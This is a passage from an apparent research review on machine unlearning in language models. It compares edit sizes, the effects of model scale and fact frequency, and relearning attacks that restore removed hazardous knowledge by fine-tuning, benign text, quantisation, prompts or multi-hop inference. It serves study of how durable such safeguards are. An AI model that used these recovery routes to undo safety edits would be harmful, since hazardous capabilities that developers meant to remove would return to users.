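In Gemma, the number of edited features ranged from 4 for ancient Rome to 17 for guns, but this number didn't determine how well the edit worked. Editing four features cut accuracy on ancient Rome to 2.7% of its original level, while editing seven for uranium cut accuracy only to 36.8%. The uranium features mostly represented nuclear matters in general, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that erasure worked better when features matched the concept closely. The number of directions an edit needs therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the topic.

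A low score right after the edit also did not reliably predict how much knowledge would return. The score for golf fell to 3.8% and then rose to 76.9%, whereas the score for gambling fell only to 10% and then rose to 26.6%. PISCES edits only MLP weights, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads also store some knowledge.

### An edit that changed answers more than knowledge

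Hazardous and legitimate requests often use the same vocabulary, so an edit aimed at one can damage the other. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent this by first finding the directions that benign requests use. The method runs benign questions, each paired with a similar hazardous one, through the model and takes the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of their activations. If these directions are the columns of V, the edit adds to a weight matrix

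ΔW = (α/k) B A (I − VVᵀ),

where A and B are thin trainable matrices, α sets the scale and k is the rank. An activation h made up entirely of the benign directions satisfies (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so the edit leaves the layer's response to it unchanged.

Ronchetti used a rank of 8 and edited only the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Training lowered the probability of 800 passages about hacking and included no examples of refusal. The benign directions took up only 8% of the dimensions in those layers on average, which left plenty of room for the edit.

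In Qwen3.5-4B, the edit cut compliance with 519 held-out hazardous requests from 17.92% to 1.54%. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test whether the model can recognise correct answers, fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, a difference of about 26 of the 1,987 questions.

The two tests can diverge this far because the open-ended test counts a refusal as success, while the multiple-choice test compares only the scores the model gives to the letters A to D, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't affect it. Ronchetti suggests that the edit made technical continuations less probable, which left the refusals that the model already favoured. The result for SmolLM3-3B supports this, since that model complied with 98.8% of hazardous requests before the edit and still hardly ever refused after it. Recognition may also have survived partly because the edit changed only late layers, so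 the earlier layers could still retrieve the answer.

The change in behaviour also depended on context. When Ronchetti placed one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request, the edited model complied with 15.80% of the requests, ten times as many as without the example. The unedited model complied with 37.38%.

Granite-4.2-3B's score on the cybersecurity questions did fall sharply, from 38.4% to 28.1%. But its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so the edit had damaged the model's general ability along with any hazardous knowledge. None of the settings Ronchetti tried produced a large drop on WMDP without a drop on MMLU.

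Ronchetti also fine-tuned the edited Qwen model for 100 steps on more hacking text, and its WMDP accuracy did not recover. This is weak evidence that the edit is durable, because the edit had lowered accuracy by only about one point. Ronchetti acknowledges that an attacker who has narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to choose among them.

### How many directions the edits used

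The edits were all small, but their sizes are hard to compare. A feature is one direction at one layer, while an adapter's rank limits the change to each weight matrix.

| Edit | Target | Parameters | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scrubbing, *LEACE* | Part of speech | 160M–30B | About 17 directions at every layer |
| Feature clamping, Farrell and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 2B | 10–20 features at one layer |
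| PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Single topics | 2B | 4–17 features per topic across layers |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, Ronchetti | Hacking | 3B–4B | Rank 8 in each of 8–10 layers |

These are the sizes that researchers chose or that their methods produced, not the smallest that would have worked. The edits also had different effects. Erasing seventeen directions per layer removed all linear information about part of speech, whereas a rank-8 edit in several layers barely changed what Qwen could recognise about hacking.

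Which directions an edit changes may matter as much as how many. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few components with the highest variance, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive that after T steps an attacker recovers a share of roughly

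1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a component with variance σ², where c is a constant. The largest components therefore come back first.

Xiao and colleagues then directed unlearning towards the low-variance components. Adding this to RMU alone hardly helped, as an attack still restored accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for ordinary RMU and 57.6% for the original model. Their best combination of methods lowered accuracy to 25.9%, and the attack raised it only to 31.6%. A small edit along the most prominent directions may therefore be the easiest to undo, even in a model with no redundant copies of the knowledge.

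### The missing experiment

Apparently nobody has varied both the rank of a knowledge edit and the size of the language model in the same experiment. Belrose and colleagues varied model size, but the number of tags limited the rank of their edit. Farrell and colleagues varied the number of features in a single model. Winninger compared one direction with five in Qwen3 models of four sizes, but studied refusal rather than knowledge.

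The nearest equivalent for facts comes from knowledge-graph embeddings, much simpler models that store each entity as one vector. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) varied the width of these vectors and the rank of the edits. Wider vectors more often left some directions free for an edit, but those directions lined up with the target less often. The share of workable edits therefore did not rise or fall steadily with width. These models have no layers and do not process text, so the result may not apply to language models.

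To fill the gap, researchers could use the Pythia family and a fixed set of facts that even its smallest model knows. WMDP would be a poor choice, since a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model could reliably answer only 172 of its biology questions. Dates and capital cities would be better. At each size, the researchers would erase r directions per layer, choosing them by the same procedure, and increase r from one to several hundred. Erasing r random directions would serve as the control. They would then compare

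r*(N) = the smallest r at which a model with N parameters does no better on the facts than a model that never learned them,

while allowing only a small, fixed loss of other knowledge. To catch encodings specific to one context, the test questions should use formats and languages that played no part in choosing the directions.

If the redundancy argument is right, r* should rise with N for the same facts. If r* stayed flat, the argument would be wrong for this kind of edit. If r* rose only in proportion to the width of the activation vector, a developer could compensate by enlarging the edit at the same rate. There may also be no r that meets the conditions in large models, because no linear edit can separate the facts from other knowledge.

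Researchers would also have to vary the number of facts, because erasing a thousand facts may take more directions than erasing ten, even if the model stores each one only once. Larger models tend to be more confident about the same fact, so they may need a larger edit before their answers change. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing facts on which the models were equally confident before the edit. Finally, they would fine-tune each edited model on some of the facts and test it on the rest, to find out whether an edit of rank r* had removed the facts or only hidden them.

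## Unlearning results at different model sizes

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the whole model instead of editing a few chosen directions. The loss penalises the unwanted knowledge, and training determines which weights change. Researchers have tried these methods on models of different sizes, which tests the redundancy argument more directly. If larger models hold more copies of a fact, the same method should leave more of the fact behind in them. Fine-tuning can change more of the network than a low-rank edit can, so if it worked less well on larger models, there would be reason to doubt that smaller edits would work on them either.

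### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Let x be a prompt from the forget set, y its answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that answer. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

L_GA = E[log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can go on reducing the loss until it ruins the model. Developers therefore usually add a second term computed on the retain set:

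L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

The retain term may be the ordinary training loss, in which case the combined objective is called gradient difference, or it may be a penalty for changing the model's predictions. The constant λ sets the strength of the retain term.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + ρ^β)], with ρ = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

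where π₀ is the original model and β is a positive constant. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when ρ = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less probable than it was originally. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO makes a model diverge exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

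RMU, the method that pushes activations towards a random direction, ignores answer probabilities. If h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is its value in the original model, RMU minimises

L_RMU = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + λ E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where u is a fixed random vector and c sets how far to push. The first term moves the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers little to work with. The second term holds the activations for other text in place.

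None of these losses measures whether the knowledge is still stored. Gradient ascent and NPO can succeed on the forget set's prompts without changing how the model responds to differently worded ones, and RMU can succeed by disrupting one layer.

Li and colleagues introduced RMU and WMDP in 2024 and applied RMU to three chat models. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from about 64% to 31% in Zephyr-7B, from 75% to 31% in Yi-34B and from 75% to 34% in Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher at the start and ended almost as close to guessing. Size therefore did not prevent RMU from lowering the score, though the models come from different families and the result covers only one question format.

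### The same invented biographies at four sizes

The best-controlled comparison comes from Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They invented 10,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on everyone's biographies, along with questions and answers for half of the people. The models they evaluated could complete the biographies almost perfectly, and they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, for whom they had seen only biographies. The models had therefore learned the same facts about equally well, which is rare in this literature.

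Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one kind of detail at a time, using only questions and answers. Afterwards they tested each model with questions and with the start of a biography to complete. Under gradient ascent, larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies. The scores were relative to each model's starting point and averaged over four kinds of detail and three runs. SimNPO gave a similar trend.

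This is the strongest evidence that unlearning leaves more behind in larger models, and it is consistent with the kind of redundancy most likely to make a small edit fail. A larger model may encode a person's employer separately for questions and for biographies, so that unlearning from questions misses the second encoding. But the model may instead store the fact once and reach it by two routes, and larger models might have enough spare capacity for unlearning to block the route from questions and leave the other intact. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a developer who trained and tested only on questions would wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

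Training the models to reply "I don't know" had an even more superficial effect. Biography completion never fell below 98%, probably because the models memorised the new reply. The largest model in the experiment is less than one-thirtieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, so the trend may not continue at the sizes that developers release.

### Other results in which larger models kept more

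Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduce PURGE, a method that samples several answers to each question, rewards those that contain no terms from a forbidden list, and trains the model towards those that scored above their group's average. They applied it to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested what the models still knew about the famous people they were meant to forget. The larger the model, the more it still recalled, whether the test used fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions or adversarial prompts.

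Zaradoukas and colleagues conclude that knowledge is harder to remove from larger models. But they compare only the scores after unlearning, and larger models could probably answer more questions about famous people beforehand. This matters because PURGE removes only a little knowledge. In their main experiment, on a 3.8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the score on direct questions from 0.523 to 0.422, about four fifths of the original. A model that starts with a higher score will therefore usually end with one, even if its knowledge is no harder to remove.

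Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) report scores from before unlearning in *The Silence of the Facts*. They built a benchmark called UNLamb from 11,600 real-world questions and ranked the facts by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the questions, then applied unlearning to either the most or the least popular tenth of the facts. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains.

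Larger models scored higher on the popular facts after RMU (0.354, 0.532 and 0.882 in order of size), but they had also scored higher before it (0.456, 0.816 and 1.000). The table therefore gives each score after RMU as a share of the starting score, with the corresponding share for facts outside both forget sets in brackets.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 22% (60%) | 11% (26%) | 19% (41%) |
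| Gradient difference | 71% (95%) | 64% (94%) | 100% (100%) |
| NPO | 28% (70%) | 66% (37%) | 41% (84%) |
| RMU | 78% (78%) | 65% (72%) | 88% (60%) |

None of the four methods shows a steady trend across model sizes when results are measured relative to the starting scores. Under three of them, the 3B model kept a smaller share of the popular facts than either the 1B or the 8B model. The smaller models are also a poor baseline because they had little to forget, scoring only 0.160 and 0.211 on the rare facts before unlearning, even after fine-tuning on the answers. Borisiuk and colleagues accept that results at those sizes are hard to interpret.

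*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 forgot people's identities less readily than the 7-billion version did. The paper attributes this to greater redundancy in the larger model, but that is an interpretation of the unlearning scores. A stronger initial memory in the larger model would produce the same pattern.

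### Results in which size made no difference or helped

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tests models from the Qwen 2.5 family on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Every model first learned the facts by fine-tuning. Larger models learned them better, especially word for word. In the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the score by about 1.9 on the original questions and about 1.3 on paraphrased ones.

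After unlearning, the difference largely disappeared, and models of all sizes retained similar amounts of the forget set on both original and paraphrased questions. Larger models performed better on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. This suggests that unlearning is easier in larger models, because the same amount of forgetting does less damage to the knowledge they should keep.

The method's stopping rule explains part of this result. Margin Self-Correction lowers each forgotten token's score until it is no longer far above those of the most likely alternatives, and training stops once this holds for enough tokens. Models of every size therefore train to roughly the same level of forgetting. But Di Gennaro and colleagues found the same pattern with SimNPO, which has no such rule. A more serious limitation is that the models had learned the facts in a brief round of fine-tuning. Facts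 that appear in thousands of documents during a model's original training may be stored more widely.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where the knowledge was stored. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and restricted training on each group of people to a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on details of other people and prompted them up to 200 times about each forgotten person. The 7B model revealed far fewer of the forgotten details than the 1B model.

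Boglioni and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, since their attack may work less well on the larger model. The models also belong to different OLMo generations. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points but the 1B model's by less than 3, so some of the 7B model's apparent forgetting under that method could be general damage. The other methods harmed the 7B model far less, but it had an advantage with them too.

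The experiment also shows that unlearning can fail to target the weights that hold the knowledge, even when there are no spare copies. The researchers measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change distinguished the weights that held the details to be forgotten from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO scored between 0.51 and 0.52 at both model sizes, although it almost stopped the models from giving the answers. A version of gradient difference that could change only the correct weights scored about 0.91. SimNPO thus suppressed the answers mostly by changing other weights, and it was no less precise in the larger model.

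*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that gradient ascent barely affected LLaVA-1.5-7B, which still answered 97.62% of questions about the targeted people correctly. In the 13B version, gradient ascent cut that accuracy to 54.76%, but accuracy on questions about other people also fell, to 66.45%. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, by contrast, found that the larger of these two models forgot less. Among Qwen3-VL models, the 8B version forgot more than the 4B version and also lost more of what it was meant to keep.

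*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how much unlearned knowledge cleverly worded prompts could recover. For facts about Harry Potter, the prompts recovered less from larger models, with correlations between size and recovery of −0.92 and −0.96 for the two unlearning methods. For facts about politicians, the correlation was +0.87 with one method and −0.12 with the other. The method with the positive correlation had barely suppressed knowledge of the politicians in the largest models, lowering Llama-2-13B's score only from 55.5% to 50.6%.

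The table summarises these comparisons.

| Source | Models | Method | Measure | Trend as size grows | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 47B | RMU | WMDP biology accuracy | Similar final scores | Different families |
| Krishnan and colleagues | GPT-2, 20M–210M | Gradient ascent, SimNPO | Biography completion | More kept | Unlearning used only questions |
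| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B–3B | PURGE | Recall about famous people | More kept | Unequal starting knowledge |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B–8B | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU | Overlap with correct answers | No steady trend | Small models knew few of the facts |
| *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Several | Exact answers about people | More kept | Stronger initial memory |
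| *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B; Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | Several | Accuracy about people | Inconsistent | Unequal damage to other knowledge |
| *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* | Several, including Llama 2 13B | Two fine-tuning methods | Recovery by prompting | Depends on topic and method | Unequal initial suppression |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 family | Margin Self-Correction, SimNPO | Overlap with correct answers | Similar amounts kept | Facts learned by brief fine-tuning |
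| Boglioni and colleagues | OLMo, 1B and 7B | SimNPO and three others | People whose details resurfaced | Fewer resurfaced | Different model generations |

### Fact frequency

How often a fact appears in the training data affects unlearning more consistently than model size does. Krishnan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as another. Unlearning either group's employers cut the smallest model's question answering to below 20%, but the model kept about 20 points more of its ability to complete the frequent group's biographies. Frequent facts were harder to remove at all four model sizes.

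They found the same in OLMo-7B. Its training data is public, so they could count how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur close together. They then compared common facts with facts at least a hundred times rarer. For the same loss of other abilities, the model kept more of the common facts than of the rare ones. Sometimes it stopped answering questions about common facts correctly but still recognized the correct answer when shown it with the question, scoring at least 99% on that test.

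Borisiuk and colleagues report a less uniform effect. In the 8B Llama model, gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but they also did more damage to other knowledge. Gradient difference and RMU left more of the popular facts in place. In Gemma 7B, gradient ascent cut the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Popular facts are therefore harder to remove without damaging other knowledge.

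They attribute this to popular facts being encoded redundantly across the training documents. However, a model trained on a fact a thousand times may hold a single, stronger version of it in its weights rather than several copies, and a stronger version would also take more training to suppress. The effect of frequency can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. Developers often train larger models on more text, so a larger model may have been trained on each fact more often and would resist unlearning for that reason alone.

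When unlearning targets hazardous knowledge, a laboratory detail that appears in a few papers may be comparatively easy to remove, while textbook biology is likely to be hard. The average score on a benchmark that mixes the two could fall sharply, mostly because the model lost the rare facts.

### Tuning, difficulty and the choice of measure

A method's settings can matter more than model size. When Borisiuk and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove the rarest 15% of facts from the 8B model, a learning rate of 0.00001 left the score on those facts at 0.941. Doubling the rate cut that score to 0.021, but also cut the score on retained facts to 0.038. Using one learning rate for every size could therefore make one model look resistant to unlearning and another look easily damaged by it.

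Tuning each size separately is better but does not guarantee a fair comparison. Boglioni and colleagues did so, and SimNPO still harmed their larger model far more than their smaller one. It would be fairer to run each method at several strengths and compare how much each model forgets for the same loss of other knowledge. By that standard, Di Gennaro and colleagues' results count against the redundancy argument, since their larger models forgot as much and kept more of their other knowledge. The results for Qwen3-VL are inconclusive because the 8B model forgot more but also lost more of its other knowledge.

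Facts also vary in how hard they are to unlearn for reasons other than frequency. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the circuit, or set of connections inside a model, that contributes to each answer. They compared these circuits to choose forget sets of easy and hard facts from TOFU. With the same methods and settings, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on average with a hard forget set than with the standard one, and 3.3 points more effective with an easy one. The hard facts relied on longer pathways that reached later layers.

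A difference of 14 points is large enough to hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one. A researcher who tests each model on the facts it can answer questions about correctly will include more obscure facts for the larger models, and these may be easier or harder to unlearn than the rest. Using the same facts at every size avoids this problem. Even then, a fact could be easy to unlearn in a small model and hard in a larger one if the two retrieve it through different layers. Cheng and colleagues did not test this across sizes.

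The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. If Krishnan and colleagues had tested only question answering, they would have found that larger models unlearn at least as well as smaller ones, but the biographies showed the opposite. Most of the other comparisons test for the knowledge in a format similar to the one used for unlearning, so they could easily miss this effect. Di Gennaro and colleagues paraphrased the questions, which is a milder change than replacing them with another kind of text.

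### Tests above 10 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues note that unlearning experiments are largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *UCD* (2025) gives the reason: fine-tuning larger models takes more computing power than most academic laboratories have. With eight high-end processors, its researchers could run the existing methods only on models up to Llama-2-13B. Their own method works with Llama-2-70B, but it uses smaller models to adjust the 70B model's output and leaves the larger model's weights unchanged. The 70B result therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning removes knowledge from a model of that size.

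*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that its method, PINT, lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. Together with the RMU results for Yi-34B and Mixtral, this makes it unlikely that redundancy prevents unlearning from reducing large models to low scores on a multiple-choice test.

Poor performance on the questions used for unlearning does not settle whether the knowledge is gone. The larger models trained on invented biographies also did badly on such questions but still held much of the information. A useful test would be to question a 70B model on the same cybersecurity facts in formats not used in the unlearning, and compare the results with those for a smaller Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning the model on some of the facts would be a further check.

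### Facts that return by inference

A model may also work out a forgotten answer again by combining several facts it retained, as in the earlier examples of the synthesis route and the capital of France. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning. To prevent it, unlearning has to remove at least one premise from every chain of reasoning that leads to the forgotten fact.

A rough calculation shows why this may become harder as models improve. Suppose that a fact follows from d separate chains, each with m premises. Let p be the chance that the model knows any one premise and s the chance that it combines a full set of premises correctly. If all of these are independent, the chance that at least one chain succeeds is

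1 − (1 − s·p^m)^d.

A model may be able to infer a removed fact through any of five independent chains of three premises. If it has probability p of knowing each premise and probability s of drawing the conclusion from a chain whose premises it knows, it recovers the fact 44% of the time with p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, and more than 99% of the time with p = 0.9 and s = 0.9. Real chains share premises, so these numbers are only illustrative. But larger models usually know more and reason better, and both raise the chance of recovery even if every fact is stored exactly once.

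The usual training objective can make the problem worse. The premises from which a model could deduce a forgotten fact are often harmless facts that belong in the retain set, so the retain term trains the model to keep them. Removing them deliberately would take away useful knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues measured what happens to facts that share a subject with a forgotten one, which are among the most likely premises. When gradient ascent removed the popular facts from the 8B model, the score on these related facts fell from 1.000 to 0.318. With NPO the score was 0.773, but more of the facts targeted for removal remained. A method that damages the surrounding knowledge may prevent some deductions by accident, but it also makes the model less useful.

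There is little evidence on whether stronger reasoning makes it easier for a model to recover unlearned facts. Zaradoukas and colleagues remark that many unlearning methods become much less effective when a model reasons explicitly before it answers, but they leave tests of their own method on reasoning models to future work. Such a decline would not prove that the model deduced the answer, because a long chain of reasoning can also lead it to a stored fact that a direct question no longer retrieves. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a comparison model on the premises but never on the fact. If that model gives the fact as often as the unlearned model does, inference is enough to explain the recovery.

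An unlearned model can meet the strict definition of unlearning and still deduce the hazardous answer, because a model retrained without the forget set might deduce it too. A developer who wanted to keep the model from helping with weapons would still have failed. The remaining option is to remove some of the premises, but many of these are common scientific facts, which the experiments on frequency suggest are the hardest to remove without damaging the rest of the model.

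## Whether removed knowledge comes back when the weights are changed

To check whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it, anyone with a model's weights can change them and test the model again. The usual method is a relearning attack, which means briefly fine-tuning the edited model to see whether the knowledge comes back. Developers can run the same attack on their own model before they release it. However, if a model states a fact after being fine-tuned on it, the model may have kept the fact all along or may have learned it again from the fine-tuning.

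### Testing facts that the fine-tuning data leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem with the test outlined earlier. They start with facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and split them at random into two sets. They apply unlearning to both sets, fine-tune the model on the first, and test it on the second. Correct answers on the second set, beyond the number expected from guessing, are held-out recovery.

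The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training data had said so, the unlearned weights should have come out no different except by chance. Accuracy well above guessing on the held-out facts means that the mutual information is not zero. Accuracy near guessing is weaker evidence, because a better attack might still succeed.

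Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each run the model relearned 628 facts and answered questions on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. For every method and set, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

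Most of the knowledge was still there, but the 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much, because it includes correct guesses. The rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after relearning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed among four options would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, about 80% of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

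Deeb and Roger used RMU to remove a model's knowledge of the dates of events, applying it strongly enough that accuracy on the questions the model was meant to retain fell to 25%. Relearning still restored much of the removed knowledge, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why the removal failed.

The results differed for a fourth set, invented birthdays that the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. This supports the earlier doubt about benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach their facts in the same way.

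A measure that starts from the unlearned model's own score is the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (relearned − unlearned) / (original − unlearned),

where each term is an accuracy on the held-out facts. It is 0 if nothing comes back and 1 if everything does. Xiao and colleagues ran the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning raised it to 54.6%, a recovered fraction of 25.9/28.9, or 0.90.

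This measure is also flawed, because it can overstate how much knowledge returns. After gradient ascent on the biology questions, relearning raised accuracy from 29.0% to 69.0%, above the original model's 64.0%, for a recovered fraction of 1.14. Practice on multiple-choice questions evidently improved the model's answers for reasons other than recovered knowledge. A fairer ceiling is the original model's accuracy after the same practice, which Deeb and Roger used.

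### Relearning from loosely related text

An attacker may be able to restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning a model on text that doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, unlearned it, and then fine-tuned the model on excerpts in which no sentence contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again answered "Hermione Granger" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. In a similar experiment, a smaller model again produced the title of a fictional author's book after fine-tuning on questions about the author's other books. Such attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

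Hu and colleagues took two models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge and fine-tuned them on general paragraphs from public articles, after checking that none contained answers to the test questions. The models then answered WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the answers. In one example the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two articles. The grade measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent but wrong answer could also score well. A higher grade is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than correct answers to held-out questions.

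*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when fine-tuning on harmless text brings back removed knowledge, the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had attributed the recovery to topic. But BLUR's fine-tuning sets differed in size, so models trained for one pass received different numbers of updates, and recovery also rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, Latin filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about the characters.

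They then separated topic from form. Llama-2-7B had to forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, while the second asked for the full names of different authors in similar wording. They scored the similarity of two sentences as

1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for questions about the same authors and 0.45 for similarly worded questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors never brought the names back, but training on the similarly worded questions did so within a few updates.

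A plausible explanation is that unlearning mainly taught the model not to complete sentences of the form "The author's full name is …", and fine-tuning taught it to complete them again. The names would have stayed in the weights throughout. Consistent with this explanation, paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning suppressed the recovery. However, TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge learned from thousands of differently worded documents.

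### Recovery by compression

Developers often quantise a model to save memory, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that low-bit quantisation can bring unlearned knowledge back, and Rupa and Andy cite the same result.

Compression that rounds a model's weights could erase the small changes made by unlearning. Suppose the permitted values after rounding are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the change is lost. If unlearning moved most weights by similarly small amounts, the compressed model would be almost identical to a compressed version of the original.

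Quantisation rounds a model's weights without using any training text, so it cannot teach the model anything. If a removed fact returns after quantisation, the information was still in the weights. The information may still be there even if the fact does not return, because rounding does not undo larger edits to the weights, whether they removed the knowledge or only hid it.

Xu and colleagues applied unlearning repeatedly until some models performed badly on everything. Fine-tuning often restored these models, while quantisation, adversarial prompts and worked examples did not. Much of the fine-tuning used the forget set, so it could have retaught some of the material. Recovery was slower when they fine-tuned on unrelated text, which cannot reteach that material.

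### Why some changes come back first

Xiao and colleagues' explanation for fast recovery, mentioned earlier, is that unlearning mostly moves the dominant components of the activations, the few directions with the highest variance. The many low-variance directions are the minor components. For a component with direction v, they measure how much of the change relearning reverses by

R = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v,

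where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models.

Their derivation assumes that small weight changes affect activations linearly, and that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget set. Each training step then reverses a share cσ² of whatever change remains along a component with variance σ², where c is a constant. After T steps a share of about exp(−cσ²T) remains, which leads to the formula given earlier:

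R ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T).

After T = 100 steps, relearning reverses 1 − exp(−5), or 99%, of the change along a dominant component with cσ² = 0.05. Along a minor component with cσ² = 0.0005, it reverses only 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%. Reversing 99% along the minor component would take about 9,200 steps.

The formula alone implies only a delay, since an attacker could keep training. Xiao and colleagues also argue that how much can be learned from the relearning text depends on ρ, the share of a component's variance that texts in the same context have in common. In a batch of B examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training gradient is roughly √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)). With B = 32, this is 17 for ρ = 0.9 but only 0.6 for ρ = 0.01. At the extreme, where each fact has its own unrelated value along a component, other facts give no information about the right value for a held-out one.

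Real networks are not linear, and c may differ between directions, so the formula is a better guide to which changes return first than to how many steps an attack will take. A controlled comparison by Xiao and colleagues supports its main prediction. They removed 32 directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which steered unlearning away from those directions. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when they had removed the dominant directions, 36.9% when they had removed the next 32, and 37.6% when they had removed random ones.

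The number of copies appears nowhere in the formula, so fast relearning is not by itself a sign of redundancy.

### Unlearning only what is specific to a fact

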